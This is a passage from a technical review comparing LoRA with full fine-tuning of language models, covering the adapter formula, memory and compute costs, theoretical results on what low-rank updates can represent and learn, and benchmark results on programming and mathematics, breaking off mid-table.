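# LoRA versus full fine-tuning: the gap on mathematics and programming, and whether low rank acts as regularisation

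## How LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a way to give a language model further training using fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning, the older method. Full fine-tuning can change every number inside the model, while LoRA keeps those numbers fixed and trains a small add-on beside them. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method at Microsoft, and it has become the most widely used of the methods designed to save resources. Some researchers find LoRA as good as full fine-tuning, while others find it clearly behind on mathematics and programming. Some also see LoRA's restriction as partly a benefit, because a model that changes less may keep more of its earlier abilities.

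### Weights, updates and three kinds of training

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. The model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a rectangular grid of numbers, called weights, that turns an input list x into an output list Wx. Each weight sets how strongly one entry of the input affects one entry of the output.

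Each layer of a transformer, the usual design for language models, has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens and has four matrices, called query, key, value and output. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token separately. In Llama, Meta's family of open models, the MLP has three matrices per layer, and these hold most of the model's weights.

Training adjusts a model's weights in many small steps. Each step measures the log loss, which is the average negative log-probability the model assigns to the correct next token. It then computes the gradient, which shows how changing each weight would affect the loss. An optimiser uses the gradient to adjust the weights so as to lower the loss, and the learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. Pretraining repeats this over trillions of tokens of general text. Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues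 on narrower data. With any fine-tuning method, a weight matrix W becomes W′ = W + ΔW, where ΔW is the update. Full fine-tuning puts no limit on the form of ΔW.

Three kinds of further training recur in the debate, and they differ enormously in how much they give a model to absorb.

- Continued pretraining keeps the original objective, next-token prediction, and applies it to billions of tokens of raw text from one domain. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code in one such experiment.
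- Supervised fine-tuning, or instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to reproduce example answers to prompts. The mathematics set in the same study had 395,000 question-answer pairs, about 103 million tokens.
- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards has no example answers to copy. The model writes its own, a program checks each one (for a mathematics problem, by comparing the final number), and training makes the successful answers more likely. In one experiment in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems.

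### The LoRA formula

LoRA replaces the free update ΔW with a product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + (alpha/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. W stays frozen, and only A and B train. Together, the pairs of thin matrices across the model make up the adapter. (Some papers swap the two letters.)

The number r, called the rank, is usually small, often between 8 and 64. The product BA is a sum of r pieces, each made from one row of A and one column of B. Each piece uses its row to measure how much of a certain pattern the input contains, then adds its column to the output in proportion. A rank-16 adapter can therefore respond to at most 16 independent patterns in the input to its matrix, while a full update to a 4096 by 4096 matrix could respond to 4096.

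Hu and colleagues fill A with random numbers and B with zeros. The product BA is then zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained model. Setting both to zero would not work. Each matrix's gradient is proportional to the other matrix, so neither would ever change. With only B at zero, the first step changes B alone, and A begins to change once B is no longer zero.

The scaling factor alpha sets how strongly the adapter acts. Dividing by the rank r turns the sum of r pieces into an average, which keeps the expected size of the first change the same at any rank. Hu and colleagues set alpha to the first rank they tried and did not tune it, but later researchers dispute this choice.

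Using LoRA also requires choosing which matrices get an adapter. The original experiments adapted only attention matrices, usually just the query and value matrices, and froze the MLP "both for simplicity and parameter-efficiency". Common practice now is to adapt every matrix in both attention and the MLP.

Each attention matrix in Llama-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, is 4096 by 4096 and so has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 adapter for one of them needs 4096 × 16 = 65,536 parameters for B and the same for A, a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the original. *LoRAFusion* (Zhu, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives 0.39% for this case, which counts only one of the two thin matrices. The number of parameters is proportional to the rank, so rank 1 needs 8,192 and rank 256 needs about 2.1 million, or 12.5% of the original. At rank 2048 the adapter has as many parameters as the matrix itself, but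 its update can have at most half the full rank.

### Memory, storage and serving

People use LoRA mainly to save memory. Adam, the usual family of optimisers, keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. Biderman and colleagues calculate the memory needed for a model with 7 billion weights, at 4 bytes per number. Each weight, with its gradient and two averages, takes 16 bytes, so full fine-tuning needs at least 112 GB. If a LoRA adapter adds 1% to the parameter count, those 70 million parameters also take 16 bytes each, but the frozen weights need no gradient or averages and can be stored in 2 bytes each. The total is about 15 GB. For a model ten times as large, Zhu and colleagues give 1,120 GB for full fine-tuning and 142 GB for LoRA.

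These sums leave out activations, the intermediate results that training stores for every token in a batch, and LoRA does little to reduce those. When Biderman and colleagues measured peak memory on a machine with eight GPUs, LoRA saved about 40% at small batch sizes and about 15% at larger ones. Splitting the optimiser's data across many GPUs also narrows LoRA's memory advantage. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-weight model over eight GPUs needs about 14 GB on each, less than LoRA needs on a single GPU.

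Adapters also take up little storage. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB by using rank-4 adapters on the query and value matrices. One shared model and a hundred adapters would take about 354 GB, compared with 35 TB for a hundred full copies.

After training, an operator can either add (alpha/r)BA into W or keep the adapter separate. Adding it gives an ordinary model that runs exactly as fast as the original. Keeping it separate adds a little computation to each request but lets one copy of the base model serve many customers. *S-LoRA* (2023) describes a system that serves thousands of adapters from one machine. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (2025) describes cloud clusters with hundreds of adapters, in one case 500 of about 2 GB each. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter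 training* let developers attach adapters of about 160 MB to the language model built into version 26 of its operating systems, including on phones. Each adapter worked with only one version of the model, so developers had to retrain for each new version, and Apple's toolkit does not support version 27 or later of the operating systems.

Thinking Machines has a commercial interest in LoRA. Its fine-tuning service, Tinker, uses LoRA to run several customers' training jobs in parallel, according to The Decoder. This interest matters when judging the company's favourable results for LoRA, though it does not make them wrong.

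### Less arithmetic, but often more time

LoRA also appears to save computation. Thinking Machines count the multiplications for one square matrix with N rows and N columns, for a single token. Full fine-tuning does three jobs:

1. The forward pass computes Wx, which takes N² multiplications.
2. The backward pass carries the error signal back through W to the earlier layers, another N².
3. The backward pass also computes the gradient for W itself, another N².

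For an N × N weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes 3N² multiply-adds per token: N² each for the forward pass, the gradient with respect to the layer's input, and the gradient with respect to the weights. LoRA still needs the first two, because the frozen matrix remains part of the model and earlier layers need gradients, but it skips the third. It also performs all three computations for each of its two thin matrices, which have NR entries each, where R is the rank. This adds 6NR, for a total of 2N² + 6NR.

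Dividing by 3N² gives a ratio of 2/3 + 2R/N. For the 4096 by 4096 matrix, this is 67% at rank 16 and 79% at rank 256, and the saving disappears at rank N/6, or about 680. The count omits the arithmetic that attention does between tokens, which matters for long texts. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states that LoRA adds arithmetic in training. That is true of the forward pass alone, but at ordinary ranks the gradient that LoRA skips would take far more arithmetic than the adapter adds.

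LoRA does not always train faster than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA processed about 15% fewer tokens per second at the same batch size, using a standard public library that they had not optimised. Ko (2025), in *LoRA Is Slower Than You Think*, timed three models of up to 1.5 billion weights on one GPU. For the largest, with texts of 512 tokens, a forward and backward pass took 222 milliseconds with LoRA and 177 with full fine-tuning. LoRA was faster in only one of Ko's twelve comparisons, by about 2%. The original LoRA paper, however, reported that LoRA was faster for GPT-3, with each GPU handling 43.1 tokens per second, compared with 32.5 for full fine-tuning.

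Zhu and colleagues attribute most of the lost time to memory traffic. A modern GPU can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. Multiplying by a thin matrix of rank 16 uses only about 16 operations per byte, so the processor mostly waits for data. Adding LoRA to a layer increased memory traffic by a factor of up to 2.64 and slowed the layer's forward pass by about 40% compared with the same layer frozen. The slowdown was about the same at ranks 16 and 32, which fits this explanation because the amount of arithmetic grows with rank. Their more efficient code recovered part of the loss, running 1.27 times as fast on average as the default version.

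LoRA needs roughly two thirds of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning, but that ratio is a poor predictor of training time. Whether LoRA finishes sooner depends on the software, the size of the model, and whether the user uses the freed memory to run larger batches or to train on fewer machines.

### Why anyone expected a small update to be enough

The idea behind LoRA grew out of work on intrinsic dimension. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) asked how many numbers have to be adjusted to train a neural network. They froze a network at its random starting point, picked d random directions in the space of all its weights, and trained only the d distances to move along them. They raised d until the network reached 90% of the score from ordinary training, and called that d the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

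Their toy case has 1,000 parameters and requires only that the first hundred sum to 1, the second hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. These ten conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can change without breaking any of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 1,000 minus 990, or 10. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds a general definition on the same subtraction, total parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions. The measured intrinsic dimension was about 750 for a network with 199,210 weights that classifies handwritten digits.

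*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) repeated the measurement from pretrained weights. Training 207 numbers was enough for RoBERTa-Large, a language model with 355 million weights, to reach the 90% mark on a test of whether two sentences are paraphrases. Larger models tended to need fewer numbers, and harder tasks needed more.

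This is suggestive evidence for LoRA, but it has two gaps. First, the 90% threshold is loose. If full fine-tuning solves 64% of a set of mathematics problems, a method that solves 58% passes, and some of the differences now in dispute are smaller than that. Li and colleagues observed that completely matching a well-tuned network could take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights. Second, a change with few dimensions need not have low rank. A single random direction in weight space has only one adjustable number, but moving along it generally makes a full-rank change to every matrix. Hu and colleagues proposed low rank as a further hypothesis and tested it by training models.

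Their results looked like parity or slightly better. Where the table shows a range, they ran LoRA at two adapter sizes.

| Model | Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | GLUE, sentence classification (average) | 86.4 | 87.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | GLUE (average) | 88.9 | 89.0 |
| DeBERTa XXL | GLUE (average) | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | E2E, descriptions from data (BLEU) | 68.2 | 70.4 |
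| GPT-3 | WikiSQL, questions into database queries (% correct) | 73.8 | 73.4–74.0 |
| GPT-3 | MNLI, whether one sentence follows from another (% correct) | 89.5 | 91.6–91.7 |
| GPT-3 | SAMSum, summaries of chats (ROUGE-1) | 52.0 | 53.4–53.8 |

Rank hardly mattered. On WikiSQL, with adapters on the query and value matrices, GPT-3 scored 73.4 at rank 1 and 73.5 at rank 64.

These tasks are easy by present standards. Biderman and colleagues call classification tasks such as MNLI "quite trivial" for models with billions of weights. None of the tasks in the table is mathematical, and the closest to programming is writing a single database query. In one of the LoRA paper's baselines, training only GPT-3's bias terms, the constants that a layer adds after multiplying, scored 91.0 on MNLI, also beating full fine-tuning. Either the full fine-tuning run was weak or the task needed very little learning.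 For the smaller models, the full fine-tuning scores came from earlier publications, so nobody had tuned the two methods side by side. Hu and colleagues said in a footnote that they did not expect a small rank to suffice for every task, and gave a new language as an example where retraining the whole model could certainly do better.

### The two questions

Since then, researchers have debated whether LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning and whether its restriction is useful in itself. Biderman and colleagues reported a substantial gap in programming and mathematics, while Thinking Machines reported no gap on datasets small enough to fit within the adapter's capacity.

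The usual question about LoRA's usefulness is whether it "regularises", which can mean two things. It can mean protecting against overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new examples of the same task. Comparing performance on training problems and new ones tests for this. It can also mean protecting against forgetting, where a model loses abilities outside the training domain, and re-running unrelated benchmarks tests for that. A model fine-tuned on algebra might solve new algebra problems very well and still have become worse at common-sense questions, so evidence about overfitting does not settle whether a model has lost other abilities.

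As Biderman and colleagues point out, a model that changes less will trivially forget less, and one left untouched would forget nothing. LoRA's restriction is therefore useful against forgetting only if it preserves more of the old abilities for the same amount of new learning. The methods should be compared by their learning-forgetting frontiers, which are the best trade-offs between learning and forgetting that each can reach across all its settings.

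## Mathematical arguments about what a low-rank update can represent, store and reach

LoRA could fall behind full fine-tuning for three separate reasons. The first is expressivity, if no low-rank update does the job well. The second is capacity, if the adapter has too few parameters to hold what the data contain. The third is optimisation, if a good update exists and fits in the adapter but training does not find it in the time available. These problems call for different remedies, because a higher rank improves expressivity and capacity but may do little for optimisation.

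### Expressivity: whether a good low-rank update exists

Every matrix can be written as a sum of rank-one pieces whose sizes, from largest to smallest, are its singular values. A classical result shows that the best rank-r approximation keeps the r largest pieces, and its worst-case error equals the next singular value. A rank-16 adapter on a single matrix can therefore at best supply the sixteen largest pieces of the ideal update, leaving out the rest.

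Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, studied networks with adapters on many layers. They begin with a linear network, in which L frozen square matrices multiply the input one after another, and ask how closely the adapted network can approximate a single target matrix. Let E be the target minus the product of the frozen matrices. With a rank-R adapter on each layer, the smallest possible error is the (RL + 1)th largest singular value of E. The ranks add up across layers, so 32 layers with rank-16 adapters could together make a correction of rank 512. This is because the adapted product expands into the old product plus L terms, each of rank at most R. If the frozen matrices are invertible, one can solve for the adapter that produces any desired term.

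Real networks put a nonlinear function between the matrices. Zeng and Lee treat ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Their theorem has these conditions:

- The frozen network has L layers and the target network has L*, with L at least as large as L*, and every layer has width D. Each target layer corresponds to a group of M frozen layers, where M is L/L* rounded down.
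- The frozen matrices, and certain low-rank corrections of their products, are invertible. Randomly drawn weights meet this condition with probability 1.
- The biases are trainable and the inputs are bounded.
- For every target layer, take the rank of the difference between that layer and the product of its group of frozen layers. R is at least the largest of these ranks divided by M.

Rank-R adapters then exist that make the frozen network compute exactly the target's function. The proof uses large biases to keep the numbers inside each group positive, so ReLU has no effect there and the linear result applies. For randomly drawn networks, a rank of D/M is enough, which means about twice as many trainable parameters as the target has weights. Zeng and Lee tested this on networks of width 16 with M = 2, and the error fell to about zero at rank 8, as expected.

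"The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation" proves that adapters can turn one transformer into any other of the same shape if their rank is half the embedding size (the length of the list that represents each token). In Llama-2-7B that would be rank 2048, at which an adapter on an attention matrix has as many parameters as the matrix itself. The theorem does not cover Llama-2, because the proof leaves out skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and needs trainable biases, which Llama-2 lacks.

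The theorem settles little about mathematics or programming. It concerns copying a known network, whereas fine-tuning starts from data, and many different weight settings may solve the same problems. It would be more useful to know the rank of the smallest adequate correction, but the theorem takes that rank as an input. The rank it requires is also sufficient but not necessary, since ordinary training at low ranks in the small ReLU networks found better adapters than the ones in the proof.

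Zeng and Lee prove that when the adapters' rank is lower than required, the error has an upper limit that grows with the singular values the adapters cannot capture. LoRA should therefore approximate the needed change well when a few large singular values account for most of it. Biderman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning produces updates with ranks 10 to 100 times those of typical adapters, though this does not rule out a low-rank update that works equally well.

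### Capacity: whether the adapter can hold the information

The usual estimate of capacity comes from Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained language models from scratch on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. Each person had a randomly drawn birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. A city drawn from a list of 200 carries log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, and the five attributes together carry about 47 bits. They measured how much the models could recall and found that a sufficiently trained model stores about 2 bits per parameter, over a wide range of sizes and designs.

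Thinking Machines use a standard result from data compression to estimate how much information is needed to memorise a dataset. A model that gives the correct next token a probability p can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, which is its log loss. If a sender and a receiver start with the same model and both train it on each batch after it is sent, the receiver can rebuild the whole dataset from a message whose length is the sum of the losses during the first pass through the data. That sum is therefore an upper bound on the information needed, and it comes to about 1 bit per token for typical language-model datasets.

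Both figures are easy to apply to Llama-2-7B. Each of its 32 layers has four attention matrices of 4096 by 4096 and three MLP matrices of 4096 by 11,008. Adapters on all of these matrices have 2.5 million parameters per unit of rank. Rank 16 gives 40 million parameters, or 80 million bits, and rank 256 gives 640 million parameters, or 1.28 billion bits. The table compares these totals with three of the datasets that Biderman and colleagues used.

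| Dataset | Upper bound at 1 bit per token | As a multiple of rank-16 capacity | As a multiple of rank-256 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magicoder-Evol-Instruct (programming questions and answers) | 73 million bits | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| MetaMathQA (mathematics questions and answers) | 103 million bits | 1.3 | 0.08 |
| StarCoder-Python (raw code) | 20 billion bits | 250 | 16 |

The raw code exceeds the capacity of both adapters many times over, so the estimate implies a gap there. The mathematics set is slightly too big for rank 16 and would fit at rank 21. The programming questions fit at rank 16 with a little room to spare, yet Biderman and colleagues measured a clear gap there. The estimate leaves out some factors that would make a gap more likely and others that would make it less likely.

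The estimate of how much the model needs to store is too high, because memorising a program includes storing its variable names, the wording of its comments and many other arbitrary choices, most of which do not help with a new problem. Thinking Machines acknowledge this and leave the real requirement as an open question. By the same arithmetic, all of Llama-2-7B's weights could hold about 13.5 billion bits, so full fine-tuning could not memorise 20 billion tokens of code either. A model can still learn from a dataset that is too large for it to memorise. But if the model needs to store less than the estimate in the table, the gap at rank 16 becomes harder to explain.

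A model reaches the limit of 2 bits per parameter only after very long training. Allen-Zhu and Li had to show each fact about 1,000 times. With 100 exposures, their models stored only 1 bit per parameter. At that rate a rank-16 adapter would hold 40 million bits, too few for the programming set, and Biderman and colleagues went through that set at most 16 times. Irrelevant text also reduces storage. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, models with 100 exposures to the useful facts stored about a twentieth as much of them as they did without it.

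An adapter might also store less per parameter than a whole model. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters on frozen models to memorise sequences of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Each sequence carries exactly 704 bits and has no pattern to exploit, so an adapter can reduce the bits needed to encode it only by storing information about it. The table gives their results for a small model with 2.2 million weights.

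| What trains | Trainable parameters | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Every weight (full fine-tuning) | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 2.03 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 2.39 |

The assumption of 2 bits per parameter is therefore reasonable for adapters, and if anything a little low. But capacity also depends on which layers are adapted and on the frozen network. Adapters on the MLP stored about 50% more than adapters of about the same size on attention. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an ordinary pretrained model, they stored more than four times as much per parameter (2.27 bits against 0.53). On a network with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the frozen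 output layer could not give any token a probability above about 2%. Adding one trainable number to scale the outputs raised the capacity to 3.23 bits per parameter.

These readings also needed many repetitions. The rank-16 runs used 4,096 sequences in batches of 512, so each sequence came up about 2,000 times in the shortest run and about 32,000 times in the longest. Across the set-ups, the shortest runs stored 14 to 34% less than the longest. Fine-tuning on mathematics or code shows each example only a few times, so an adapter in ordinary use is probably far below its storage limit, and how fast it absorbs information matters at least as much as how much it can hold. I would take the estimate as a warning when a dataset is many times larger than the adapter can store, but I would not conclude from it that LoRA will match full fine-tuning whenever the data fit.

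### Optimisation: whether training finds the update

Full fine-tuning moves each weight matrix directly along its gradient. LoRA cannot do this, because W is frozen and the gradient has to act through A and B. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the adapted matrix W′, let η be the learning rate, and write s for alpha/r. The chain rule gives

gradient for B = s G Aᵀ

gradient for A = s Bᵀ G

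where Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged. After one small step of plain gradient descent, the adapted matrix has changed by approximately

−ηs² (G AᵀA + B Bᵀ G)

while full fine-tuning would have changed it by −ηG. The factor AᵀA keeps only the part of G that acts on the r input patterns in A, and BBᵀ keeps only the part that writes to the r output directions in B. Anything in G outside both has no effect on that step. He and colleagues describe the adapter as a gradient compressor, since A first squeezes the gradient into r dimensions and then expands it again. (Adam rescales the gradients of A and B entry by entry, so the formula is only a guide to practical training.)

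At the first step B is zero, and only the term with AᵀA remains. At rank 16, a random set of input directions for a 4096 by 4096 matrix captures on average 0.4% of the gradient's squared length. Losing the rest need not do serious harm, because the effect on the model's predictions is what matters.

The neural tangent kernel makes this precise. While the weights stay close to where they began, the model's outputs change almost in proportion to the weights. A training step on token i then changes the prediction for token j in proportion to the dot product of their two gradients. The table of all these dot products is the kernel, and it determines how training proceeds. For one matrix at one token position, the gradient is the product of an error signal e and an input x, so the entry for tokens i and j is

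full fine-tuning: (eᵢ · eⱼ)(xᵢ · xⱼ)

LoRA at the start: s² (eᵢ · eⱼ)(Axᵢ · Axⱼ)

Multiplying by a random matrix roughly preserves dot products, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. For two unrelated inputs of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√r, or 0.25 at rank 16 and 0.06 at rank 256. The complete kernel sums over all the adapted matrices (224 in Llama-2-7B), and their random errors partly cancel. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) proved that LoRA approximately preserves the kernel of full fine-tuning, and the two methods reached comparable scores in its experiments.

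Thinking Machines use this argument to explain why adapters should go on every layer. Matrices with more weights usually contribute more to the sum, and in Llama-2-7B the MLP has two thirds of each layer's weights. Adapters on attention alone would reproduce a kernel without the MLP's terms, so early training would differ from full fine-tuning at any rank. But the argument applies only early in training or when changes are small. Once B has grown and A has begun to move, the approximation is no longer guaranteed to hold, and training on billions of tokens of code may well take a model past that point.

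A further worry concerns where training ends up. Because LoRA multiplies two trainable matrices, its loss can have spurious local minima, which are points where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, studied this under the kernel approximation, for N training examples with K outputs each. They proved two things:

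- Full fine-tuning has a best solution whose rank r satisfies r(r+1)/2 ≤ KN.
- If LoRA's rank satisfies r(r+1)/2 > KN, there are no spurious local minima, and gradient descent can find a best solution. Strictly, the proof needs a tiny random term added to the loss, which nobody uses in practice.

Their language tests used 32 examples with two labels, so KN is 64 and rank 11 is enough. In language modelling, K is the vocabulary size, which is 32,000 for Llama-2. Meeting the condition for a single predicted token would then take rank 253, and even rank 4096 would cover only 262 tokens. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a real mathematics or programming dataset, though LoRA may still work well there because the condition is sufficient, not necessary.

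The experiments in the same paper may be more informative than the theorem. Every rank reached the same final loss, but lower ranks took longer. Jang and colleagues suggest that a low rank creates flat regions that slow training. If so, an adapter can have enough expressivity and capacity and still learn less than full fine-tuning in a fixed number of steps. Thinking Machines also found that large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, whatever the rank, and suspects that the product BA is the cause.

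*LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum* (Kim, Kim and Ryu, 2025) drops the kernel approximation and relies instead on weight decay, a common penalty that pulls the entries of A and B towards zero. Applying it to both matrices is equivalent to penalising the sum of the singular values of their product, which favours low rank. Kim and colleagues assume that full fine-tuning under that penalty has a best solution of rank no higher than LoRA's, and that the loss curves upwards around this solution for low-rank changes. Training can then settle at a best solution, or at a bad one that uses all r available directions and lies far away. The bad outcome would be easy to notice, which is why the paper says LoRA "fails loudly". It is also unlikely, because training starts from a zero update and weight decay keeps the update small. Kim and colleagues produced the failure only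 by starting from large random values.

The paper's own measurements show how much the theorem depends on its assumptions. Without weight decay, full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-base to classify the sentiment of sentences gave an update of rank 749 out of a possible 768. Weight decay of 0.005 reduced the rank to 5, and 0.01 reduced it to 3. The theorem therefore compares LoRA with full fine-tuning under weight decay, and a run without weight decay might fit the data better. The curvature assumption held at ranks 8, 16 and 32 but failed at rank 64, so the theorem does not cover the higher ranks that people use for harder tasks. It also does not address how long training takes.

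### Generalisation: whether low rank guarantees good results on new examples

A model with fewer adjustable numbers has less room to fit accidents in its training data, and PAC-Bayes theory turns this intuition into guarantees. A common form, which *PAC-tuning* (2023) gives, holds with probability 1 − δ over the choice of m training examples:

error on new examples ≤ training error + √((KL + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

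KL measures how far the trained model departs from a guess fixed before anyone saw the data. If a file of b bits can describe the adapter, KL is at most roughly 0.69b, so an adapter that compresses well gets a better guarantee. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) explains that a bound is vacuous if it is trivially true, for instance if it limits a classifier's error to above 100%.

The bound is vacuous for an ordinary adapter. If 2 bits per parameter are enough to describe the rank-16 adapter for Llama-2-7B, the added term is about 8.4 with MetaMathQA's 395,000 examples, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require an adapter of about 11,400 bits, less than 1.5 kilobytes. Even this calculation is generous, because the theorem assumes independent examples and MetaMathQA consists of rewritten versions of a smaller set of problems.

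Researchers have obtained meaningful bounds by making the trained part far smaller. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) used SubLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter only along random directions, much as Li and colleagues did when they measured intrinsic dimension. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) used much smaller adapters on models that judge whether a chatbot's answer is safe, and in the smallest case trained one number per layer. For a model with 32 layers, at 2 bits per number plus a shared 16-bit scale, the whole adapter takes 80 bits. With 10,000 examples, the formula above would add only about 5 percentage points to the training error. Such tiny adapters work because the models could already judge safety and needed only a small adjustment, so there is no reason to expect an 80-bit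 adapter to teach a model to program.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a bound for standard LoRA that grows with the square root of the number of adapter parameters divided by the amount of data. It reports meaningful per-token bounds for Llama-2 at rank 16, with adapters on the query and value matrices. For a dataset the size of Alpaca (52,000 instruction examples), the bound becomes vacuous above rank 32. The bound doesn't predict which rank will do best, because a model can perform very well even when its bound is loose. Biderman and colleagues saw scores on new problems improve with rank, even though the bound gets looser as the rank rises.

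Jang and colleagues also prove a generalisation bound that bears on whether low rank acts as regularisation. In their kernel setting, the excess error on new data shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows with the sum of the singular values of the best possible update. LoRA's rank does not appear in the bound. The guarantee comes from weight decay set to a particular strength, and it should also hold for a full update trained under the equivalent penalty.

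## Benchmark experiments on programming and mathematics

The mathematical arguments give reasons to expect a gap but do not predict its size, so most of the debate has depended on benchmark scores. The most influential study is *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, which Biderman and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Some of LoRA's scores rose sharply between the first version, posted in May of that year, and the revision posted in September.

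### Earlier reports for and against a gap

Researchers already disagreed before that study about whether LoRA matches full fine-tuning, as Biderman and colleagues describe in their review of earlier work. The original LoRA paper and QLoRA, by Tim Dettmers and colleagues, both supported parity. QLoRA saves further memory by compressing the frozen weights and training an ordinary adapter on top. Dettmers and colleagues fine-tuned the first Llama models, from 7 to 65 billion weights, on two collections of instructions with example answers. QLoRA matched full fine-tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. MMLU draws mostly on knowledge from pretraining, so a method can match full fine-tuning there without teaching the model much.

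Two other projects found a gap. Tülu 2 (Ivison et al., 2023) trained Llama-2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on a mixture of conversations, reasoning, mathematics and code. QLoRA did worse than full fine-tuning over a set of tests that included mathematics and programming, though QLoRA also compresses the base model, which may have caused part of the gap. Astraios (Zhuo et al., 2024) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on five kinds of programming task, using models of up to 16 billion parameters, and LoRA did worse. It used rank 8, at the bottom of the usual range, so a larger adapter might have done better.

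### Four datasets and two tests

Biderman and colleagues varied the domain, the amount of data and the rank in one study. They trained Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B separately on four datasets, two of raw text and two of questions with answers.

- StarCoder-Python is Python code from public GitHub repositories with permissive licences.
- OpenWebMath has 14.7 billion tokens from web pages about mathematics, such as a forum discussion of the odds of a particular poker hand. Biderman and colleagues trained on up to 20 billion tokens, so the longest runs repeated some pages. About 75% of the pages in a sample contained mathematical notation, but nearly all were in English prose.
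- Magicoder-Evol-Instruct-110K has 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers. Its makers had GPT-4 rewrite simpler questions to make them harder. One example asks for a different kind of loop in a short script and for a fix to a bug.
- MetaMathQA consists of mathematics questions with worked answers. Its makers took the training questions of two benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, and used GPT-3.5 to produce variations. Some rephrase the question, some add a new solution, and some run the problem backwards. One original question asks how many of 48 students remain on a bus after half get off at each of three stops. The backward version says that 6 remain and asks how many there were at the start.

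Biderman and colleagues used two benchmarks to measure what the models had learned. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. Each gives the first line of a Python function and a description of what it should do. The model writes the rest, and an answer counts as correct if it passes all the problem's automatic checks. They drew 50 answers per problem and reported the average share that passed. GSM8K has 8,500 primary-school word problems, of which 1,319 form the test set. The model sees five worked examples and then gives one answer to each problem.

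In the revised version, the adapters covered every attention and MLP matrix, at ranks 16, 64 and 256, with alpha set to twice the rank. The supervised runs lasted 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 epochs. For continued pretraining, each setting had one main run of 20 billion tokens. Results for shorter durations came from taking a checkpoint at about 80% of the shorter duration and training for the rest of it while lowering the learning rate.

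The learning rate was tuned separately for each method. On the question-answer sets, LoRA's best rate was 10 to 20 times that of full fine-tuning. For continued pretraining on code, however, both methods used the same rate.

### Results of continued pretraining

Full fine-tuning was clearly ahead on raw text. The table gives scores on HumanEval after training on StarCoder-Python.

| Billions of tokens | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
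|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 0.141 | 0.154 | 0.159 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 0.141 | 0.157 | 0.176 | 0.194 | 0.196 |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.143 | 0.159 | 0.208 | 0.211 | 0.224 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.172 | 0.218 | 0.258 | 0.255 | 0.263 |

On HumanEval, the best adapter scored 0.224 after 20 billion tokens, about what full fine-tuning scored after 4 billion. At rank 16, the gap between the two methods grew from 0.031 at 1 billion tokens to 0.101 at 20 billion, which fits Biderman and colleagues' description of a gap that grows with more data. At rank 256, however, the gap was widest at 4 billion tokens (0.059) and then narrowed to 0.039. An adapter that had run out of capacity should fall further behind as the data grow, so the rank-256 scores look more like slow learning, although HumanEval is too small a test to confirm this.

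The mathematics runs, which GSM8K measured, fit the idea of a limit better. The untrained model scored 0.145.

| Billions of tokens | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 20 |
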